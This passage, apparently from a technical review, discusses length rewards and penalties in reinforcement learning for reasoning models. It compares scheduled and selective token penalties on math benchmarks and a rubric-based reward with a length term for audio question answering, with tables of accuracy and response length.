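The averaging in the PPO formula probably contributed to the shortening. It creates a bias that may reduce the number of tokens a model uses on problems it can solve, though it can also waste tokens on problems the model can't solve. GRPO was less suitable for this phase because once the model could reliably solve the eight problems, all the advantages fell to zero and progress stopped.

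### Rewarding length first and penalising it later

A developer might want a model to explore at length while it is still learning and to be brief afterwards. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, built a reward that switches from the first aim to the second during training. The program fits a straight line to the model's recent accuracy. While accuracy is rising quickly enough, wrong answers lose less reward if they contain more useful text. Once improvement slows, longer wrong answers lose more reward, and this penalty grows with each further step.

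The method identifies useful text with a scoring function that rates how much each token contributes in context. The full method combines the schedule with a penalty on only the tokens that score poorly. Liu, Cao and colleagues tested these parts on the 1.5-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They also tried other published length rewards, including O1-Pruner, which penalises length in every response, and the one used for Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They trained all the versions in the table with PPO.

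| Length reward | MATH-500 | TheoremQA (applying theorems) | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4%, 2,771 tokens | 32.3%, 4,146 tokens | 26.7%, 6,961 tokens |
| O1-Pruner | 74.4%, 991 tokens | 28.6%, 524 tokens | 26.7%, 5,958 tokens |
| Kimi k1.5 | 80.4%, 1,692 tokens | 34.4%, 2,136 tokens | 33.3%, 5,159 tokens |
| Schedule only | 79.0%, 2,204 tokens | 33.9%, 2,632 tokens | 30.0%, 5,047 tokens |
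| Selective penalty only | 81.4%, 1,734 tokens | 36.0%, 2,841 tokens | 40.0%, 5,138 tokens |
| Schedule and selective penalty | 82.2%, 894 tokens | 36.8%, 1,648 tokens | 33.3%, 2,943 tokens |

O1-Pruner's penalty made MATH-500 responses 64% shorter but lowered accuracy by seven points. The full method made responses even shorter without losing accuracy, so brevity alone can't explain O1-Pruner's drop in accuracy. Penalising every response probably removed steps that the model needed.

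The schedule alone gave mixed results. Compared with training without a length reward, it lowered accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K (from 85.4% to 84.3% on GSM8K) but raised it on TheoremQA and, by one problem, on AIME 2024. Adding the schedule to the selective penalty mainly saved computation, by making responses 24% to 48% shorter. Accuracy changed by less than one point on three of the four benchmarks and fell by two problems on AIME 2024.

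Some incentive for longer reasoning may still help during training. The selective version also included one, and removing it lowered accuracy on all four benchmarks, including by 3.6 points on MATH-500. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that longer attempts give a model more chances to find a correct answer.

The token limit probably exaggerates how much the methods that shortened responses improved accuracy. The paper's length-adjusted scores imply a limit of about 8,000 tokens per response. Without a length reward, the model averaged 6,961 tokens on AIME 2024, so many of its responses probably hit the limit before finishing. Before this training, the same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 16.7% on that contest in this paper, but between 27.7% and 32.5% in the studies by Ling and colleagues, Tan and colleagues, and Fatemi and colleagues, where its responses averaged over 12,000 tokens.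 A length penalty is useful when responses must fit a tight limit, but a developer could get some of the same benefit by raising the limit.

Accuracy and token counts also don't measure whether a model trained to reason more briefly still expresses uncertainty, or whether a person checking its work could follow the remaining steps.

### When another reward encourages longer answers

A length penalty can also offset a different part of the reward. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B to answer multiple-choice questions about recordings. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote criteria for good reasoning about each recording and checked which ones a response met. Longer responses tend to meet more criteria, so the researchers added a term to the reward:

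0.15 × (1 − L/256)

where L is the number of tokens in the reasoning. The criteria were together worth up to 0.5. With five criteria of equal weight, meeting one more would earn 0.1, and about 170 extra tokens would cancel that out. Padding therefore costs reward unless it meets another criterion.

| Weight of the length term | MMAU | MMAR | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2% | 64.6% | 65.2% |
| 0.05 | 77.4% | 63.7% | 64.3% |
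| 0.10 | 77.7% | 66.1% | 65.6% |
| 0.15 | 78.0% | 65.8% | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 77.2% | 64.4% | 64.7% |

Yu and colleagues report that responses became too long when the penalty weight was small and that reasoning was compressed too much when it was large. The scores on these three audio benchmarks fit that account, but the differences are small. MMAU and MMAR have 1,000 questions each, so one percentage point is ten questions. A weight of 0.05 also did worse than no penalty on two of the benchmarks, which wouldn't be expected if scores simply rose and then fell as the weight increased.

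The study also includes a model trained with GRPO on correct answers and the right format, without the criteria or the length term. When asked why an uncle in a recording says his last line after his nephew corrects his Superman impression, this model wrongly answered that he was explaining the impression. Its whole reasoning was one sentence restating that answer. The model trained with the criteria worked through the conversation and correctly concluded that the uncle had mistaken the correction for praise. The first model was trained without a length penalty, so a reward for correct answers can by itself leave a model with very brief reasoning that does little to support its answer.
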